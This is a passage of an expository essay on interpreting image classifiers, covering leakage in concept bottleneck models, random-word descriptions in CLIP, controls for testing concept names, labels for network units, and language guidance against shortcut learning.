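Random errors in the concept labels did little harm because they averaged out in training, but systematic errors don't average out. If a labelling program applies "boat" to every image that contains water, the bottleneck learns to detect water under the label "boat". Schmalwasser and colleagues show that the learned concept stays correct only if the labelling errors are unrelated to the network's internal numbers. A labelling program whose errors depend on compression would break this condition if the network's internal numbers also depend on compression.

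The third row shows what can happen when the concept pictures come from another source, in this case a set of abstract patterns. Schmalwasser and colleagues propose a warning sign that requires no concept labels for the task. It is the estimated distance between the concept pictures and the task pictures, 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the error rate of a classifier trained to tell the two sets apart. On the drawn shapes, this distance had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual errors of the concept scores.

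The distance may often be large for photographs. Liu and He's network distinguished ImageNet images from those in a close replica with 81.8% accuracy, which would give a distance of 1.27 out of a maximum of 2. Their network learned from pixels, while this check uses only the fixed network's internal numbers, so the values aren't directly comparable. But if pictures of "striped" things come from a collection with its own compression or resizing, the concept vector for "striped" may include traces of that processing.

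### Random words in place of descriptions

Random words have also matched real descriptions in a simpler use of CLIP, where nobody trains a classifier at all. CLIP can label a picture by comparing it with a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a waffle". Earlier researchers had improved its accuracy by asking GPT-3 for several visual descriptions of each class, such as "a round shape", and averaging the matches. Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, replaced the descriptions with random words and strings of characters, so that a phrase might end in "which has foot loud". These are averages over eight collections of pictures:

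| Text for each class | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Class name alone | 57.34% |
| Class name and GPT-3 descriptions | 58.56% |
| Class name and one random set of GPT-3 descriptions, the same for every class | 58.16% |
| Class name and random words or characters | 58.57% |

The gain apparently came from averaging over many versions of the phrase, not from the content of the descriptions. Picking the best match for each class lowered accuracy, although it should also have helped if CLIP were using the descriptions. Roth and colleagues did find that meaning helped somewhat. Adding a broad category, such as "food", to the random words raised the average to 59.47%, and also including the GPT-3 descriptions raised it to 60.21%.

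Every phrase still contained the class name, so the experiment doesn't show that random words alone can identify a waffle. Srivastava and colleagues rightly call this a very different setting from leakage in bottlenecks. The experiment does show that if accuracy rises after descriptions are added, that is weak evidence that the model uses the properties described.

### What a fair control would be

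Swapping the names of all the concepts in a trained concept bottleneck would not change its accuracy, so accuracy alone can't show that the names are right. Testing the names requires a comparison whose result depends on them.

One part of it is a bottleneck of random directions from the same network, with the same number of concepts per class. Rounding the scores to yes or no would leave much less room for leakage, since five yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 32 cases. The structure of the bottleneck also matters. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) arranges concepts in a hierarchy, so each step of a decision can use only some of them. Random concepts gained less accuracy in this hierarchy than in a flat list, but they still reached 75%.

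The second part is a set of true concept labels, ideally from people who don't know which class each picture belongs to. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* trains one classifier on true concept labels and another on the bottleneck's scores, then compares how well they predict the class. If the classifier trained on the scores is more accurate, the scores must contain information that the true concept labels don't.

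A low leakage score doesn't show that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as how much more the predicted concepts reveal about the label than the true concepts do. One model scored 0.0017, compared with 0.1084 for the worst, because it bypassed its concepts and predicted the label from the image. So one should also check that the model's decision depends on its concepts. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) removes the most important concepts one by one and measures how quickly accuracy falls. With random concepts it fell slowly, because the information was spread across them.

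To test for features that resist description, an engineer could also plant a known trace by mildly compressing half the pictures in each class. The engineer would then build the bottleneck from a list of concepts that doesn't mention compression, and train a classifier to predict from the concept scores which pictures were compressed. If the classifier succeeded, part of the accuracy credited to named concepts in an ordinary dataset could come from traces of image processing.

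### Labels for a network's own parts

Bottlenecks usually start with words and look for matching directions in the network, but one can also start with the network's parts and look for words that describe them. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) extracts directions from an encoder's output, has a multimodal model summarise and score each one, and builds a bottleneck from a selection of them. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) splits CLIP's output into contributions from its attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of a picture. For each head, a program picks the phrases whose directions account for most of the variation in that head's output. Some heads had a clear theme, such as colour or location, while others had none that people could recognise.

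A good label should predict when a unit will be active on new pictures. Suppose a unit is active on 10% of pictures, the label "striped" fits 5% of pictures, and the unit is active on 90% of those. The label is usually right when it applies, but striped pictures that activate the unit make up only 4.5% of all pictures, so more than half of the unit's activity is unexplained. A list of the pictures that activate the unit most strongly would probably hide this, because they might all be striped.

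Tests with human raters often measure whether a description seems to fit, rather than whether the classifier uses what it describes. Taghanaki and colleagues asked raters how many of the ten words TExplain produced for a classifier's internal numbers matched the picture, and whether the top word was relevant to the classifier's answer. The raters mostly found that the words fitted. But words from a good caption would pass both tests even if the classifier ignored everything they described.

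Counting how many units have a predictive label would be more informative, but the count still couldn't be converted into the share of a classifier's accuracy that the labels explain. The classifier might depend on a faint signal spread over thousands of units, even if each unit has a correct label for its most visible activity.

### Coining new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people should invent words where existing ones don't fit a network's concepts. They see understanding as a problem of communication between people and machines that divide up the world differently, and propose new words both for human concepts that machines lack and for machine concepts that people lack. Their demonstrations used language models. In one, they taught a model a new word that let users control the length of its answers. People could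 already describe length, so this shows that a machine can learn a new word, but not that people can learn one for a concept they have never had.

The bottleneck method makes it simple to coin words for features of images. Yuksekgonul and colleagues needed only 50 pairs of pictures to define a concept vector, and the difference within each pair doesn't have to be visible to people. Fifty mildly compressed photographs and their originals would define a vector for compression, which an engineer could then add to the list of concepts under any name. People already use words for things they can't perceive, such as "radioactive", which is useful because a Geiger counter can detect radioactivity.

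A word of this kind wouldn't appear in ordinary captions, so an auditor would have to run the measuring program on every picture. Someone would also have to suspect the feature first, as with processing traces. A word for a quirk of one network would not be useful for another network.

### Guiding training with language

Language might also keep a classifier from learning a shortcut. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (Gowda, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways of doing this. In explicit guidance, a language model converts a description of each class into a list of numbers, and training rewards the vision network for treating two pictures as similar when their class descriptions are similar. In implicit guidance, the vision network's internal numbers for a picture pass through a fixed block of a language model before reaching the final classifier.

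They tested both on three shortcuts. In the first, every CIFAR-10 class had its own colour tint in training. In the second, hair colour strongly predicted whether a face was male or female, and in the third, the background indicated the kind of bird. These links did not hold in the test pictures.

| Shortcut | No guidance | Explicit | Implicit | Share of errors removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
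| Colour tint | 16.5% | 18.2% | 18.5% | 2% with either |
| Hair colour | 61.3% | 72.1% | 75.9% | 28% and 38% |
| Background | 62.6% | 64.3% | 65.2% | 5% and 7% |

Guidance helped far less against the tint than against hair colour. The gain of about two points on the tint was hardly larger than the 1.8-point variation between runs without guidance. But guidance also helped little against backgrounds, which are easy to name, so the results don't show that language works better against nameable cues.

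A tint is easy to name too ("reddish", for example). The poor result more likely occurred because each class had a unique tint, which made the shortcut extremely reliable in training. The guidance also describes the classes, not the shortcuts, so it isn't obvious why a shortcut's name would matter.

In the hair-colour test by Gowda and colleagues, explicit guidance raised accuracy by 10.8 points with the correct descriptions and by 7.6 points when each class was given the wrong one, so about 70% of the gain didn't require the right descriptions. Using a language model with random weights still raised accuracy by 6.0 points. For implicit guidance, scrambling the weights of the language block left 9.7 of the 14.6 points. Gowda and colleagues conclude that the meaning of the descriptions drives the gains from explicit guidance, which fits their results on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures better, where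 wrong descriptions lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 93.1%.

Gowda and colleagues also attacked the CIFAR-10 networks with adversarial perturbations. Explicit guidance improved accuracy somewhat at every strength of attack. Implicit guidance did worse than no guidance against weak attacks and better against strong ones. Language guidance may therefore slightly reduce reliance on some non-robust features, but they didn't repeat the controls with wrong descriptions for these attacks or for the tint. Running those controls with a tint too faint for people to notice would better test whether language helps against features that resist description.
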